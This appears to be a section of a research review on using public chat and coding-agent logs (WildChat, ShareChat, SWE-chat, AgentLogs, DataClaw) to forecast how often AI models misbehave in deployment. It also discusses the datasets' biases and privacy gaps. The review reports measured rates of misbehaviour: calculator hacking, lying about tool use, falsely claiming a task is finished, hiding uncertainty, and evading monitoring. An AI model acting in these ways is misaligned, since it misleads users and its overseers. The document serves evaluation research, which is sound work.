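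Suh and Chang then took three pairs of collections and selected conversations from each so that the two matched in topic, purpose of the request, how users followed up, and length. Random guesses about which of the two collections a conversation came from would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was between 78.7% and 86.2% before matching and fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points after it. Users of the different services evidently differ in ways that the usual categories don't capture.

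This is a reason to replay several public collections and report each one separately, though it doesn't prove that models misbehave at different rates with those users, since a classifier may pick up harmless habits of phrasing. If the forecasts agree, the choice of collection probably matters little for that behaviour. If one collection gives a rate five times as high as another, averaging the two would hide that difference, which is the most useful result.

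### Forecasts from WildChat

OpenAI is one of the few organisations that can check forecasts from public chats against real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the next reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The mean error of the resulting forecasts was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private traffic. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old.

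The replays were less useful for comparing models. They identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, though this is clearly above chance.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts were informative but rough. Tests using WildChat also found calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at about the right rate, although the WildChat conversations had ended long before that model existed. Old prefixes can evidently expose a new fault if it appears in response to ordinary requests.

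The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. A few very large misses probably account for much of that figure, since Sheahan and Carroll also report a mean error of only 3.6× over all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The real rates came from ChatGPT, not Codex, so the test does not show how well WildChat would forecast the behaviour of a coding agent. WildChat would presumably do worse at that, since its conversations are short and mostly involve no tools.

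Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge honesty. Without it, the mean error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in the three-model study, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the wider one. Errors for concealed uncertainty rose much more, roughly tripling. A grader often needs to know that a model had doubts in order to tell whether it hid them.

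OpenAI had two other advantages that an outsider may lack. It ran the replays with the same safety systems as ChatGPT, whereas someone who pays for direct access to the model may get different instructions and filters. The second advantage is that WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than those of other developers. Williams and colleagues raise this second possibility and encourage other companies to run the same check.

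### Newer records of chats

WildChat has grown since the version OpenAI tested. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a newer release called WildChat-4.8M runs to 31 July 2025. The public version contains about 3.2 million conversations.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built ShareChat, an alternative that covers five services, by searching the Internet Archive for links that users had created to share their conversations publicly. It contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. These average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, so they are better suited to testing what happens later in a conversation. ShareChat also keeps some details that other collections omit, such as the sources a chatbot cited. But about 72% of the conversations come from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

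Yan and colleagues argue that people behave more naturally when they decide to share a conversation only afterwards, since they don't know at the time that researchers will read it. That is plausible, but letting people choose what to share introduces another bias, because they probably share conversations that are impressive or funny and keep embarrassing ones private. An automated filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Estimates from ShareChat of how often users ask for harmful things might therefore be too low. The users agreed to make their chats public, which is not quite the same as agreeing to take part in research.

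### Newer records of coding agents

The supply of agent records grew quickly in 2026. The table lists the main public ones that include users' requests and the agents' tool calls.

| Record | Size | How the sessions became available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | almost 18,000 sessions | Developers chose to log and publish them | Abandoned work |
| SpecStory files | 14,789 sessions | Developers put chat histories in public repositories | Private projects |
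| AgentLogs | 363,624 tasks | GitHub shows them on public projects | Agents other than Copilot |
| DataClaw | no reliable total | Owners select, redact and upload them | Whatever owners hold back |

Developers contribute to SWE-chat by installing a logging tool and publishing its records along with their code. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that these are early adopters who may not resemble other users, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Sessions that a developer gave up on are likely to be missing. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and each deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected its SpecStory files by searching GitHub for chat histories that developers had exported, and found them in 1,441 repositories.

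*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the bias towards success by including failed tasks. GitHub, which hosts software projects, displays an abridged log whenever someone gives its cloud agent a task on a public project. Richards and colleagues downloaded the full logs from 40,565 projects up to 29 September 2026. Each run starts in a fresh, isolated environment, which should make it easier to re-create than work on somebody's laptop. However, the logs often don't store the instructions or comments that prompted a run in an easily usable form, and a quarter of the runs have no record of which model did the work. Nearly all the runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent.

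Richards and colleagues did not ask the developers for permission. GitHub's rules allow anyone to collect public data, and the logs were already visible in abridged form. But the dataset includes usernames, and a developer who asked an agent to fix a bug may not have expected the whole exchange to end up in a research collection.

With DataClaw, the owner of each session chooses which projects to include, reviews the automatic redactions and then approves publication, according to DataClaw's *Export your coding agent conversations to Hugging Face as structured data*. The tool comes with a warning that its redaction is not foolproof, and it doesn't redact images. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a stricter procedure, in which the tool first confirms that the code is public and a maintainer reviews each donation. Since April 2026, programmers have also been able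 to upload session files to Hugging Face without preprocessing them, according to Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026). This is convenient, but it makes it easy to publish a password by mistake.

Stricter privacy protections can make a record useless for replay. Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, which released 4,265 conversations from 43 developers but removed the prompts, tool inputs and agents' output. Researchers at Microsoft studied 13.5 million conversations with coding agents and published only totals. Such totals could still help an outsider weight public sessions by length or number of tool calls.

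With these records, outsiders can already build a rough mixed set. They can measure some failures without replaying any sessions. For example, Baumann and colleagues report that a team at Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. To test a new model, outsiders can replay the sessions whose code they can restore and add scripted events to some. They should compare the results with real sessions by models from the same family, because differences in writing style alone can make a session look more or less like a test. Li and colleagues, who drew most of their coding sessions from DataClaw, caution that their collection is unlikely to match any one company's traffic.

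For chat, OpenAI's work with WildChat gives outsiders some idea of how large their forecasting errors will be, at least with OpenAI's models. No such check exists for coding agents. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers validate open, consented datasets against their own private traffic, which they could do without releasing any conversations. Until a developer does this for agents, outsiders can use the public records to find failures, but can't know whether a forecast based on them is wrong by a factor of two or fifty.
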